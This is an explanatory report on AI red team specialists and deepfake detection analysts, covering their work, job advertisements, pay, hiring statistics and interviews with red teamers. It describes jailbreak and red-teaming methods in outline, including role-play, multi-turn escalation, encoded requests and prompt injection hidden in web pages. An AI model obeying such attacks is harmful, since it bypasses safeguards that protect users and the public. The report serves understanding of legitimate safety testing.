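# Red team specialists and deepfake detection analysts: the work, the skills and how many are hired

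## What the two jobs are

Red team specialists and deepfake detection analysts do work that spread with generative AI, software that produces text, pictures, sound and video on request. A red team specialist attacks an AI system so that its developer learns of failures before outsiders exploit them. A deepfake detection analyst judges whether someone made or altered a picture, recording or video with AI.

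SecureBio's testing of OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra, released on November 17, 2026, is an example of the first job. SecureBio is an organisation that tests AI models for biological risks, and OpenAI gave it early access on October 26. Its testers wanted to know how much the model could help someone do harm with biology, and whether it would. They compared its scores on sets of hard questions with experts' scores, had virologists question it by hand, and sent it requests that it ought to refuse. OpenAI protects its models with separate filtering software and also relies on the model's own tendency to refuse. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a weakness in the model's own refusals. With the filters off, an early version refused only 2.1% of one set of dangerous requests, while earlier models had refused them all. SecureBio delivered preliminary findings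 on October 30, OpenAI sent updated versions on November 6, and on the retest the model refused every request. With the filters on, the system had blocked these requests from the start. The model's own refusals still matter because attackers sometimes get around filters and developers sometimes switch them off for trusted customers.

The second job, deepfake detection, can begin with a suspicious voicemail. Nisos' *The Rise of Synthetic Audio Deepfakes* (2020) describes one received by an employee of a technology company, apparently from the chief executive, asking for a call back to "finalize an urgent business deal". The employee passed the message to the legal department instead of calling back. Investigators at Nisos, a security firm, traced the number to an internet telephone service but found no registered owner. They then examined the recording as a spectrogram, which plots a sound's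 frequencies over time, and saw repeated high-frequency spikes that were absent from a comparable recording of a human voice. The speech was also choppy, and when they amplified the recording they heard no background noise, which is unusual for a real phone call. They judged the voice synthetic but could not identify the software used to make it without tens or hundreds more files from the same attacker.

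In November 2026 US prosecutors announced charges against three people whom they accuse of stealing about $129 million. ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026) describes the alleged method: an email to the accounting department, then a phone or video call in which AI mimicked the chief executive's voice and sometimes image, then wiring instructions from a fake lawyer. Nisos told companies in 2020 that the technology could not mimic a person through an entire phone call, a claim that now looks outdated.

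### Where the work came from

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name "red team" to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own side and red for the enemy. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) traces it instead to the US military during the Cold War, when the presumed enemy was the Soviet Union. In both accounts, the military assigned some of its own people to play the enemy. According to Majumdar and colleagues, the US National Security Agency applied the idea to computers in the 1980s, using independent evaluators who played attackers against classified systems. In the 1990s, companies and agencies hired similar groups, called "tiger teams".

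*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) proposed extending red teaming to AI, especially to attacks on machine-learning models and the use of AI in hacking. Few people in the field took notice until ChatGPT came out in November 2022. By August 2023 the White House was co-hosting a public contest at DEF CON, a hacker conference, where visitors tried to make eight language models misbehave. The challenges included getting a model to confidently give a wrong answer to a maths problem or reveal a fake credit card number, according to *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?* by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

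CSET also objected to the name, because a security red team breaks into something as a real intruder would, whereas typing awkward requests into a chatbot is closer to stress testing. It also doesn't test whether someone could steal the model or poison its training data. The official American definition is broad enough to include all of this. NIST's *artificial intelligence red-teaming* entry, from the US standards agency, defines it as a "structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". NTIA's *Glossary of Terms*, from the US telecommunications agency, adds that dedicated teams do most of it, using adversarial methods, and that the flaws include harmful or discriminatory output and unforeseen behaviour. ISO/IEC (2025) registered a project for an international standard giving guidance on AI red teaming in April 2025, and it was still in development in March 2026.

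The dispute over what "red teaming" means is partly about whom to hire. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues that AI red teaming is a specialised branch of security red teaming, which would favour security professionals who learn some machine learning. Majumdar and colleagues also want to draw on security experience, but they think the field now concentrates on flaws in the model and has stopped questioning the whole plan, including whether anyone needs the system. A team needs policy people, ethicists and subject specialists to do that. A virologist who questions a model about pathogens, for example, need not be a hacker. It is therefore more practical to define AI red teaming broadly, as testing an AI system by trying to make it fail or cause harm, the way an adversary or a careless user might. A red team specialist is anyone paid to do this.

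Deepfake detection developed separately, from the forensic examination of photographs and sound recordings. Courts have long needed to know whether a tape is authentic. In 1974 a panel of engineers examined an eighteen-and-a-half-minute gap in a White House tape from the Watergate affair and found signs of at least five separate erasures. Photographic examiners learned to look for the traces that a real camera leaves in a file. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026) still lists the search for these traces as one family of detection methods, though the traces weaken once somebody has stripped the metadata or heavily processed the file.

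Earlier examiners mostly looked for changes to an original, such as cuts, splices and erasures. Because a picture or voice made entirely by AI has no original, examiners added detectors, which are programs that score how likely a piece of media is to be AI-made. Some detectors analyze single frames of a video, others analyze how frames follow one another, and others check whether the sound and picture match.

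### How the work runs

A red team starts by choosing which risks to test. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) lists questions to settle first: what the team is testing, which safeguards are already in place, what kind of attacker the team is imitating, which weakness it hopes to find and what will count as success. The team then designs and runs its tests, judges how serious each failure is, reports to the developer and tests again after the fix.

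*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how the testing company Scale AI grades its tests for hacking risks. The team writes down its list of risks and its scoring rules before testing, because otherwise two reviewers can read the same conversation and disagree about whether anything went wrong. Graders first score the user's request without reading the model's reply, because the same request looks more malicious after a dangerous reply than after a harmless one. Then they score how much closer the reply brought the user to doing damage. A program that scans for security holes is a medium-grade finding if the user wanted to check their own code, but a critical one if the user named a target. Refusing a legitimate request also counts as a failure, since most people who ask about security are defending something.

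Majumdar and colleagues argue that a red-team exercise is only for show unless the organisation tracks each finding, ranks it by risk, fixes it and checks that the fix has not caused a new problem.

A media check starts when an analyst receives an item that somebody else has found suspicious. The analyst looks for its provenance, which is the record of where a file came from and how people have changed it, then runs detectors, examines the item by hand, and states a conclusion and how sure they are of it. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) describes a tool that puts many of these steps in one place, with parts built by the news agency AFP. The tool reads the data attached to a file, pulls still frames out of a video, and helps to work out where a picture was taken. It also compares images with a database of fakes that fact-checkers have already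 exposed, and a match can save the analyst the rest of the work.

Political images and videos sometimes don't fit neatly into "real" or "fake". *Fit for Purpose?* (2025) describes a project in which people labelled such items based on visual flaws, context and plausibility, and specialists then reviewed the labels. Many items fell between the categories. Some were genuine war footage with a caption placing it in another country, and others were authentic news reports that contained a deepfake clip. A detector could correctly find no AI in the war footage, even though the caption would mislead viewers.

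### Who employs these people

AI developers have their own red teams. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, for example, tracks how the company's models compare with human experts on dangerous biology. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute also test models, and testing firms sell the service. One of these firms, Scale AI, lists AI laboratories, other companies and public bodies among its clients. Gillespie and colleagues note that red teams are expensive, so smaller developers turn to specialist firms.

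The work of checking suspect media is spread across more kinds of employers. Banks and other businesses do it to stop fraud, online platforms to enforce their rules, newsrooms to avoid publishing a fake, and police to establish evidence. Companies that sell detectors also employ analysts, and investigation firms like Nisos take cases for clients.

Much of this work is done by people with neither job title. Gillespie and colleagues found red teaming in "responsible AI" groups, trust and safety departments (which handle abuse on a platform) and legal offices. External red teamers, who are not on the developer's staff, do a good deal of it. *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Milton and colleagues, 2024) lists contracted experts, volunteers, crowd workers and ordinary users alongside permanent employees. OpenAI consulted more than 50 outside experts before releasing GPT-4 in 2023. Anthropic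 once recruited several hundred untrained crowd workers to make its chatbot behave badly. Some outside experts are rewarded with credits for using the model, or with reputation, and do not appear on any payroll.

The same is true of media checking, perhaps more so. In the voicemail case, an employee and a company's lawyers were the first to handle the file. *Nearly half of CISOs have been hit by AI deepfake voice calls* (Kobie, 2026) reports a survey by the research firm Gartner in which 41% of corporate security chiefs had faced deepfake attacks in the past year. *Deepfakes become a board priority once an executive falls for one* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites figures from Pindrop in which only 10% of security teams say they have defences built for the purpose. Pindrop sells such defences, so it has a reason to stress the gap, and the two surveys asked different people. Still, many companies that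 face deepfakes probably leave them to staff hired for something else. A count of people called "deepfake analyst" would leave out those staff, just as a count of "AI red teamers" would leave out the virologists.

### Planned tests, unplanned cases, and rare events

People in both jobs face opponents who adapt. Attackers split a harmful request into pieces that each look innocent, or wrap it in a cover story, so Scale AI's graders score whole conversations. Fraudsters copy methods that worked for others. A test that caught last year's failures, or a detector trained on last year's fakes, tends to lose its usefulness.

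Red teaming is usually scheduled around model releases, while deepfake analysts take cases as they arrive. SecureBio had 18 days between receiving access to a model and delivering its final report, and the model came out four days after that. A developer knows roughly when its next model is due and can book testers in advance. Employers of deepfake analysts can't predict when a fraudulent phone call or other case will come in, and sometimes a payment or a news deadline depends on the answer, which affects how many people they need on hand. The division is not strict, since some red teams keep testing after release and some platforms scan uploads all day.

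Both kinds of worker usually look for something rare, which makes their results harder to interpret than they seem. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record from the testing firm Gray Swan, puts the chance that a single attempt gets chemical-weapons help out of GPT-6.2 Astra at 1.4%. If every attempt had that chance independently, a tester who made 50 attempts would see no failures about half the time, so a session without failures is weak evidence that the model is safe.

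On the media side, the rarity of fakes means that a larger share of alarms are false. The base rate is the share of examined items that are fake. The false positive rate is the share of genuine items that a detector or a person wrongly flags. *A Hybrid Deep Learning and Forensic Approach for Robust Deepfake Detection* (2025) reports a small trial on 50 video clips, 24 of them fake. The detector caught 22 fakes and missed 2. It passed 24 genuine clips and wrongly flagged 2, a false positive rate of 2 in 26, or about 8%. Of its 24 alarms, 22 were right.

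Now suppose that a platform ran the same detector, with the same error rates, on 10,000 clips.

| Base rate | Fakes among 10,000 clips | Fakes caught | Genuine clips flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 4,583 | 385 | 92% |
| 1% | 100 | 92 | 762 | 11% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9 | 768 | 1% |

The detector is equally good in every row. But when only one clip in a hundred is fake, about eight in nine alarms are false, and somebody has to check each alarm. The 8% is uncertain because it comes from so few clips, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 25%. An analyst whose cases come from colleagues who suspect a fake sees a higher share of fakes than one who reviews everything a platform's software flags, because the colleagues have already done some sorting.

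Red teamers face a similar problem when software grades the replies. Scale AI gave six models 1,849 prompts and used an AI judge to identify harmful replies. The worst model failed on 44% of prompts, and a few mistakes by the judge would hardly change that. The two best models each failed on under 1%, or at most 18 prompts, so a handful of mistakes could account for much of their scores. Human review of the flagged replies therefore matters more for safer models.

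Evidence about who does this work and how many people employers need comes from job advertisements, interviews, organisations' accounts of their own teams, experiments, employer surveys, laws and workload calculations, none of which is a headcount. An advertisement shows what an employer wants, an interview describes one worker's experience, and an experiment measures performance under conditions the researchers chose.

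## What job advertisements ask for and offer

OpenAI has advertised for red team specialists in two fields, hacking and biology. Both posts belong to its Intelligence and Investigations team, which looks for abuse of the company's products. The person hired for the hacking post, advertised as *Red Team Specialist*, would assess how much OpenAI's models could help a real attacker and whether the company's safeguards still work as attackers get more sophisticated.

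To answer the first question, the specialist uses a model as an experienced hacker would, connecting it to tools and guiding it through a task with several steps. To answer the second, they test whether the model refuses dangerous requests, accepts legitimate ones, and withstands jailbreaks (inputs written to make a model break its safety rules). The specialist also writes software that repeats these tests across models and products, so that OpenAI can compare the results statistically.

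OpenAI wants a specialist who can tell a bad test score from a real danger. A model might fail a test by explaining an attack that rarely works or that any hacker could look up, so the specialist has to judge whether the attack is feasible and reliable, and how much the model adds to what attackers already have. The specialist also spends some time on AI agents, systems that use tools and act on information from outside. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page that an agent will read, a method called indirect prompt injection. The specialist also helps with OpenAI's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for each valid flaw they report.

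Applicants need deep knowledge of either security or model evaluation, and a working knowledge of the other. Someone who has designed model tests for years could qualify without having worked as a hacker, and so could a professional hacker who is fairly new to testing models. All applicants must be able to write code. OpenAI does not ask for a degree or a minimum number of years of experience.

Applicants for the biology post, OpenAI's *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist*, need at least eight years of technical experience with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. Experience of red teaming AI models is only "nice to have". Coding isn't required, though the specialist must know enough to work with engineers. Much of the job is directing other people's tests. The specialist writes scenarios, decides what counts as success, reviews the resulting reports, and looks for outside experts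 to bring in. The specialist also runs the company's biology bounty. They keep its challenge questions up to date, choose which applicants to admit, and make the final judgement on how severe and how new a finding is before OpenAI pays for it.

The two advertisements use the same job title for a hands-on tester who codes and a programme manager with a scientific background. People disagree about whether red teams should hire security professionals or subject specialists. OpenAI hires both, for different risks, and in biology it prioritises knowledge of the danger over knowledge of AI.

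### Red teaming by the hour

Claru, a company that recruits people online for AI projects, advertises a narrower kind of red teaming in *LLM Jailbreak Red Teamer* (2026). The tester works remotely in sessions of two to three hours. Claru's research team supplies the model, a list of types of harm and a goal for the session. The tester tries several attacks for each type of harm, such as asking outright, setting up a role-play, escalating over several messages, or disguising the request with an encoding. The tester logs the full prompt, the reply and a severity rating for every attempt, and adds a note on why any failed attempt didn't work.

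Claru wants people who think like adversaries, including researchers, security professionals and people who have competed in hacking contests. They should know the common jailbreaks, but the job doesn't involve writing attack code.

Claru's *AI Safety Red Teamer* (2026) is a part-time post with sessions of three to four hours. Most testers do three to five sessions a week, or 9 to 20 hours. The requirements include a background in security research, journalism or law, and Claru wants people who immediately look for loopholes when they read a policy. It describes the work as mentally intense and encourages breaks between sessions. Testers meet the safety team weekly to review the main findings and decide what to attack next.

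These testers do some of the same work as OpenAI's cyber specialist but have much less say over it. Claru's staff choose which harms to test and set each session's goal. OpenAI expects its specialist to turn a vague worry about risk into a test that others can repeat, then explain to security, policy and product teams what the result means.

### Media forensics jobs

Few employers advertise for a "deepfake analyst". The nearest equivalents include jobs at US intelligence contractors with "forensic" in the title. Peraton's *NMEC Forensic Audio-Video Examiner* analyses video and audio evidence for the National Media Exploitation Center, a US intelligence centre that studies captured documents and devices. The job is full time and on site in Bethesda, Maryland, and applicants need a top-secret clearance with a polygraph test. Peraton also lists professional certificates in video forensics and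 programs such as Amped Authenticate, which examiners use to check whether someone has altered a picture.

SAIC, another contractor, advertises a more junior post in the same town, *Forensic Multimedia Intel Analyst*. The analyst cleans up sound recordings, checks that media is authentic, extracts metadata, and tries to identify the device a recording came from. SAIC asks for basic to intermediate skill in signal processing and hands-on knowledge of at least one programming language or analysis tool. Like both of OpenAI's advertisements, it also asks for the ability to explain technical findings to non-technical people.

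Neither contractor makes deepfakes the main subject of the job. The clearest reference to them is in *Forensic Audio/Video Examiner*, an advertisement on ClearanceJobs, a job board for people with US security clearances. The examiner studies the geometry of shadows and reflections to find signs of editing or AI generation. In a real photograph with one source of light, a line from any point on a shadow through the part of the object that cast it leads to the light. If the lines from different objects lead to different places, someone may have combined two pictures or generated the scene. The examiner must also keep up with generative AI and give expert opinions. The job also includes enhancing poor recordings and taking measurements from pictures.

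A count of these advertisements could easily be too high. A second listing, ClearanceJobs' *Cyber Forensic Audio Video Examiner*, is for the same intelligence centre as Peraton's, lists the same software and repeats some of the wording, so the several listings could all come from one vacancy. A search for "media forensics" would also count Peraton's *Digital Media Forensics Examiner*, where "media" means storage devices. That examiner works on hard drives, memory cards and phones, and goes on deployments of 5 to 90 days.

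Reality Defender sells deepfake detectors, and the scientist in its advertisement *Applied Scientist 2* develops and tests detection software but doesn't judge individual files for customers. Applicants need a master's degree and four years of experience with deep learning, the technique behind most current AI. The company's careers page lists researchers, engineers and commercial staff, but no analysts. Its customers submit the suspicious calls and files, so the people who act on the detector's score probably work for the customers. The University of Maryland has advertised a research post for someone to make synthetic media with the latest deepfake tools.

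### What the jobs pay

| Employer and post | Main requirement | Advertised pay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, cyber red team specialist | Depth in security or model evaluation | $198,000–$320,000 a year plus equity |
| OpenAI, biosafety red teaming specialist | Eight years' technical experience | $158,400–$320,000 a year plus equity |
| Claru, jailbreak red teamer | Knowledge of jailbreaks | $55–$100 an hour |
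| Claru, part-time safety red teamer | Background in security research, journalism or law | Apparently $35–$45 an hour |
| Peraton, forensic audio-video examiner | Top-secret clearance with polygraph | $146,000–$234,000 a year |
| SAIC, forensic multimedia analyst | Top-secret clearance with polygraph | $120,001–$160,000 a year |
| Reality Defender, applied scientist | Master's degree and four years' deep learning | $110,011–$160,000 a year |

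The salary ranges for OpenAI's two posts have the same maximum, but the biology range starts at exactly 80% of the cyber range's starting figure, even though only the biology post requires a minimum amount of experience, eight years. The biology post is also the only one open to people working remotely anywhere in the United States, so OpenAI may pay less outside San Francisco and Seattle, though it doesn't explain the difference.

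Claru's advertisement for the part-time post lists the pay as "$3545/hr", presumably $35 to $45 with the dash missing. At that rate, a tester working 9 to 20 hours a week would earn $315 to $900 a week. The better-paid jailbreak post would pay $114,400 to $208,000 a year for 40 hours every week, though Claru doesn't promise anything like that many hours. The top of that range is slightly above the bottom of OpenAI's range for the cyber post.

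The red team jobs at OpenAI have higher maximum pay than the media jobs, but this is weak evidence that red teaming skills are worth more. Peraton and SAIC are paying partly for a security clearance, which takes a long time to get and which many skilled examiners lack. OpenAI is one of the richest employers in the industry and recruits in expensive cities. The table also includes no newsrooms, banks or police forces.

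### Which jobs have titles of their own

The SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, has tried to find out which AI security jobs really exist. For a careers guide in September 2026, SANS Institute (2026) screened 10,643 postings on employers' career sites and public recruitment systems. It described ten AI security roles and sorted them by how employers advertise them:

- Employers hire for four under their own titles: AI red team engineer, AI/ML security engineer, AI security architect, and AI governance and security risk lead.
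- Another five are existing security jobs to which employers have added AI duties.
- One is real work to which no employer has given a title.

SANS screened 10,643 postings, most of which may have nothing to do with AI. The number of AI security openings is far smaller. Geller (2026), in *AI security hiring focuses on red-teaming, SOC orchestration and governance*, reports that the tracker behind the guide indicates businesses are trying to hire hundreds of AI security specialists across all roles.

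Red teaming AI is therefore an established job title, at least among employers who advertise. Deepfake defence is not one of the four. It could be among the five existing jobs with extra duties, be the untitled role, or fall outside the ten. SANS's summary of the guide doesn't identify the untitled role. The subheading of Geller's article puts two kinds of job "on the horizon", countering deepfakes and overseeing the move to encryption that quantum computers can't break. SANS has only one untitled role, so that role isn't necessarily deepfake defence.

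SANS had earlier referred to thousands of AI security positions, whereas Geller refers to hundreds. ITPro's *AI is changing team structures in cybersecurity and creating new roles* reports that SANS found advertisements for "AI Identity Deepfake Defense Specialists" at $130,000 to $175,000 a year. AI red team specialists could earn up to $220,000, which is $100,000 below OpenAI's ceiling. SANS based its account on a review of UK vacancies on LinkedIn.

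The two accounts can both be true. An advertisement that appeared on LinkedIn in Britain could have closed by September, or never have been on the sites that SANS searched for the guide. A LinkedIn search also brings up jobs that merely mention AI security, while SANS read the posting of every employer it named in the guide. The SANS method is stricter and deserves more weight. Its results are consistent with a few advertisements for deepfake specialists, but not with employers commonly hiring under that name. The salary range is hard to use because it is in dollars although the vacancies were British, and ITPro doesn't say how many advertisements it is based on.

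SANS has a commercial interest in these roles. The guide matches each one to a SANS course and certificate, and SANS also runs the survey behind its *2026 Cybersecurity Workforce Research Report* (2026). An older SANS list, *AI Cybersecurity Careers* (July 2025), drew on looser evidence, namely conference talks, expert discussions and the development of SANS's own courses. It gave roles labels such as "high demand" without counting postings. Only one of its ten titles, AI/ML security engineer, exactly matches one of the four that SANS found employers using in 2026. The 2025 list had no deepfake role either.

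The job title with the fastest growth is "digital forensics analyst". Cisco's *AI Agents and the Impact on Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by an industry group called the AI Workforce Consortium, found that postings for it had grown by 453%. The consortium connects the growth with a new role, the AI forensics expert, who investigates AI systems after they fail or cause harm. These experts examine training data, records of prompts and system logs, so their work has more in common with red teaming than with deepfake detection. However, Kyu Kwak, the security chief at the education company Pearson, named deepfakes as one reason to hire them.

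Across the G7 countries, the consortium analysed 197 forensics postings from a twelve-month period that asked for AI skills, and elsewhere it estimates 150 to 200 every six months. Even if all of these were for deepfake work, that would be at most a few hundred advertisements a year.

### Whether demand is rising or falling

Counts of security job advertisements in general appear to conflict. *Cybersecurity Jobs Report, 2026 through September* (2026), from the recruitment company CyberSN, shows a sharp fall in the United States, while the consortium found growth across the G7, which includes the United States. *Cybersecurity job ads demanding AI skills double in a year* (Markovic, 2026) gives the consortium's figures for senior and junior jobs.

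| Source | Place and period | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberSN | US, January–September 2026 against the same months of 2025 | All cybersecurity postings | Down 26.4% |
| CyberSN | US, July–September 2026 against April–June | Postings for red teamers of any kind | Down 12.4% |
| CyberSN | US, January–September 2026 against the same months of 2025 | Share mentioning AI, all roles | 14.6%, down 0.5 points |
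| CyberSN | US, same periods | Share mentioning AI, offensive roles | 23.3%, up 4.8 points |
| Cisco | G7, October 2025–March 2026 against a year earlier | All cybersecurity postings | Up 9.5% |
| Cisco | G7, same periods | Share asking for AI skills | 28.5%, up from 14.2% |
| Markovic | G7, same periods | Postings with senior titles | Up 65.0% |
| Markovic | G7, same periods | Postings with junior titles | Up 5.9% |

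The two counts cover different periods, but that explains little of the difference between them. CyberSN's annual totals imply about 93,200 US postings in the last three months of 2024 and 72,100 in the last three months of 2025, a fall of 23%. Postings were also below the previous year's level in eight of the first nine months of 2026, and therefore in at least two of the first three. So CyberSN's count was falling through most of the half-year in which the consortium's was rising. Comparing 2026 with 2025 does exaggerate the decline, because 2025 was an unusually busy year. US postings in 2026 were down less than 4% from the same months of 2024.

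The difference in countries covered could explain some of the gap, but only if hiring grew very strongly outside the United States. If half of all G7 postings were American and those fell by 23% over the half-year, postings in the other six countries would have had to rise by about 42% to produce overall growth of 9.5%.

The totals probably also differ because they come from different data. The consortium took its totals from Indeed, a job site, while CyberSN used a data supplier called JobSpikr and sorted the postings by the work described, regardless of job title. The two methods differ in which jobs they count as cybersecurity.

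The consortium's figure for postings that require AI skills is about twice CyberSN's figure for postings that mention AI, though mentions ought to be more common than requirements. The consortium's figure also comes from a keyword search, so it may include postings that mention AI skills without requiring them. Different keyword lists could produce much of the difference. CyberSN's share was also rising by the end of its period, reaching 20.0% in September.

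The number of jobs can also fall while their share of postings holds steady. In CyberSN's count, the share of US postings that mentioned AI hardly changed between 2025 and 2026, but their number fell from roughly 48,000 to 34,000 because there were far fewer postings overall.

None of these figures is a count of AI red teamers. CyberSN's "red teamer" is a general security role, so its 12.4% fall in one quarter is weak evidence about the hiring of people who test AI models. The offensive roles, which also include penetration testers and application security engineers, had about 10,900 postings in nine months, and roughly 2,500 of those mentioned AI. These include both jobs attacking AI systems and ordinary hacking jobs that use AI tools. A count of security jobs would also normally leave out OpenAI's biosafety specialist.

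The consortium's analysis of security postings that involve AI agents is a better sign of demand for the skill. AI red teaming was a requirement in 27% of those postings, which fits SANS's finding that employers often add AI duties to existing security jobs. The percentage can't be converted into a number of jobs because the consortium doesn't report the total number of postings.

The growth in senior jobs matters for anybody trying to enter the field, though it starts from a small base. Only 6.7% of the G7 postings had senior titles and 0.7% had junior ones, while the rest had neither. CyberSN classed 9.5% of US postings as entry level, probably a higher figure because many jobs open to beginners don't have "junior" in the title. According to Markovic, employers ask for senior-level skills even in jobs they label entry level.

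In the United States, median advertised pay was 14.9% higher in security postings that required AI skills than in security postings overall. Seniority may also explain part of this difference, since employers may ask for AI skills more often in senior jobs, which would pay more anyway.

CyberSN sells recruitment services, so it benefits when employers pay attention to the job market. But recruiters would usually rather report a boom than a slump, which makes its main finding a little more believable. In the consortium, Indeed sells job advertising and Cisco sells security products, so both benefit from growing demand for skilled staff.

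### Vacancies and the people who fill them

CyberSN says it counts postings, "not jobs or people". An employer may advertise a post and hire nobody, or hire several people from one advertisement. Claru's red teaming notices invite applicants to create a profile and choose their areas of expertise, so one notice could bring in dozens of testers or none.

Other people start this work without answering an advertisement. OpenAI's biosafety specialist invites known experts to take part in the bounty, where they can earn money from red teaming. A bank can ask its existing fraud staff to start checking for cloned voices. That duty may be advertised only when someone leaves and the bank writes a new job description, and it may not appear even then. Advertisements therefore probably understate deepfake work more than red teaming, which at least has a title that employers use.

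Employers usually don't say how many hours each duty takes. OpenAI tells applicants that bounty reports will take up "a portion" of their time, which could mean an hour or a whole day each week. An examiner at the intelligence centre might check every file that arrives for signs of AI, or spend most of the year making muffled recordings audible.

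## What red teamers say about their working lives

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, asked 17 people in China how a red teamer's day goes and whether anyone acts on the findings. The participants test generative AI or work closely with people who do. Eight worked at technology companies, two at outside testing firms, two on government projects and five at universities. They were 20 to 35 years old according to the text, though a table lists one participant as 19. More than half had less than a year's experience, and the most experienced had four years.

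Ren and colleagues recruited red teamers through networks such as LinkedIn and WeChat, then asked them to refer others. People who refer one another often share an employer or an outlook, so these 17 interviews can't show how common a problem is in China, let alone elsewhere. But the participants were candid. Some described bosses who wanted them to find fewer problems, and one explained how her company avoids regulators' attention, which an employer would be unlikely to publish. The interviews are good evidence that such things happen.

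Company red teamers are hard to recruit for interviews. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people in eight countries who build or reuse collections of test prompts. Fifteen were PhD students. Only 3 of the 16 people invited from industry agreed to talk, compared with 19 of the other 60, perhaps because companies keep this work confidential. The interviews are more useful for understanding how researchers think about red teaming than for learning about conditions inside companies.

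### A day's work

One of the people Ren and colleagues interviewed, a 27-year-old on a company team of 15, starts his day by reading about new generative AI and gathering information on possible threats. He meets his colleagues to design tests, sets up an environment to run them in, simulates attacks and watches how the system responds. Afterwards he analyses the results, writes a report, and tells the departments concerned about the problems and his suggested improvements.

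In traditional security exercises, a red team attacks and a separate "blue team" defends and repairs. This man does some of both, because he also proposes fixes. So does a woman who tests an app for trying on clothes and make-up. Her team divides up the app each morning, and each member tests one part and tells the developers where and how to repair it.

Another participant has a much narrower job. His employer, a social media company, uses AI to write comments under people's posts, and he checks them for banned words. He and three colleagues split the list of words between them. They meet to coordinate, but they discuss only their assigned words, without any wider aim. He and the man who designs his own tests are both "internal red teamers" in the study, so a count of people with that title would include very different jobs.

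### How big the teams are

Thirteen participants gave the size of their red team.

| Where the participant worked | Team sizes reported |
|---|---|
| Technology companies and outside testing firms | 6, 8, 8, 10, 10, 15, 20–30, 50 |
| Government projects | 4, 10 |
| Universities | 7–8, 8, 10 |

The median team size is 10. The two company teams of 8 both test for racial and religious bias, so they may be the same team. The man who checks for banned words reported a team of 50, but in his interview he described a team of four. He may have counted his whole department in the first figure and only his own group in the second.

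These sizes also overstate the labour, because some members red team only part of the time. Three participants were engineers who did it alongside their main job. The team of four was all part-time interns. If each intern worked half the week, the team would equal two full-time people.

On one government project, six junior red teamers faced a blue team of seventeen senior engineers. Ren and colleagues see this imbalance as a sign of the red team's low standing. The numbers alone don't prove that, since repairing a system can take more people than finding its faults. The difference in rank is stronger evidence. A junior tester who reports a serious flaw is criticising the work of senior colleagues who outnumber the testers. One red teamer said the pressure in these sessions with the blue team was unavoidable, and that his boss had hinted that they should go easy on the other side.

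Some researchers may also think little of red teaming because of what the work involves. A postdoctoral researcher told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues that it had turned out to be "all about rewriting prompts", which he felt added little to the technology. He preferred to work on how models are trained.

### Why findings go nowhere

Ren and colleagues identify three obstacles inside organisations. One is what they call resistance, which comes largely from when testing happens. Eleven participants said that testing began only after the software had been built, and four described testing just before release. By then the company has spent its money and set a launch date, so a flaw in the basic design is expensive to fix.

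One tester's team examined an AI system for predicting the weather. They got the system to produce invented disaster reports, and managers at first thought these might make good publicity. Then the team found that it could interrupt the sensors that feed the system data, and that the defenders had no way to fix the weakness. The managers were furious and ordered the team to stop. Another tester said that by the fifth day of a test, his boss was hinting that the testers should let the blue team win to save trouble later. Both men worked for outside testing firms and mentioned weather software, so they may have been describing the same project.

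Late testing can end differently. Before releasing GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI repaired a weakness that SecureBio had found in it. But that repair changed which requests the model refused, whereas the weather system's fault lay in its architecture, which is much harder to change just before a launch.

The second obstacle is what Ren and colleagues call inertia, when habits narrow a red team's search and it finds little. One participant said that red teamers who know how developers trained a model tend to look for the faults they expect from that training and miss others. Another recalled a manager who told testers to use their imagination and avoid any method already described online, because the engineers would have dealt with it, so nobody would find out if one still worked.

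An organisation can also narrow the search by consulting experts instead of users. The makers of an AI therapy app brought in psychologists, who contributed questionnaires that work well in a clinic. Users grew impatient or confused when a chatbot asked the same questions, so the team had to shorten them. Red teams usually include subject specialists for their knowledge of a danger, but like the psychologists, these specialists may not know how people behave with a chatbot.

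The third obstacle is doing the minimum that regulators require, which Ren and colleagues call "mediocracy". An engineer at an e-commerce company said that companies in her industry often break safety rules and that regulators are unlikely to single out her employer. She said the company won't be the least compliant, but "we'll aim to be the second least". She thought that being the safest would make the product worse for customers.

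A rule that is easy to check can encourage companies to test only what a regulator will check. An outside expert who tested a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat any of them. A chatbot can pass such a test and still mislead or upset people in words that aren't on the list. The lists reflect Chinese regulation, so this example may not apply to other countries, though companies there probably face the same temptation. University researchers in the study, by contrast, took their findings to regulators themselves.

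### Hopes for automation

Participants wanted help from automated red teaming, in which software, often another AI model, writes and scores the tests. Of the 15 people in the main round of interviews, 11 had high hopes for such tools but didn't rely on them. They complained that the tools were inaccurate, performed poorly or didn't suit their needs. The man who checks for banned words said that a person still had to judge some harmful content. Another tester used ChatGPT to produce more test material, and his colleagues adopted the method.

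The study came out in November 2025, and both the tools and the models that run them have improved a great deal since the interviews. The 11 answers therefore show what red teamers thought of an earlier generation of software. Experiments are a better guide to how people and automation compare. At OpenAI, automating tests is already part of the cyber specialist's job.

How people define the work may also affect how much of it they want to automate. Of the 22 people Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed, 20 treated red teaming as a search. Nobody can try every prompt, so the task is to find as many different failures as possible with the least effort, which software does well. The other two treated it as recognising offensive or contradictory content, with people supplying the correct labels. Nineteen of the 22 tested single exchanges of a prompt and a reply, and three studied longer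 conversations. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues think single-exchange tests miss harms that build up over several turns or depend on who the user is.

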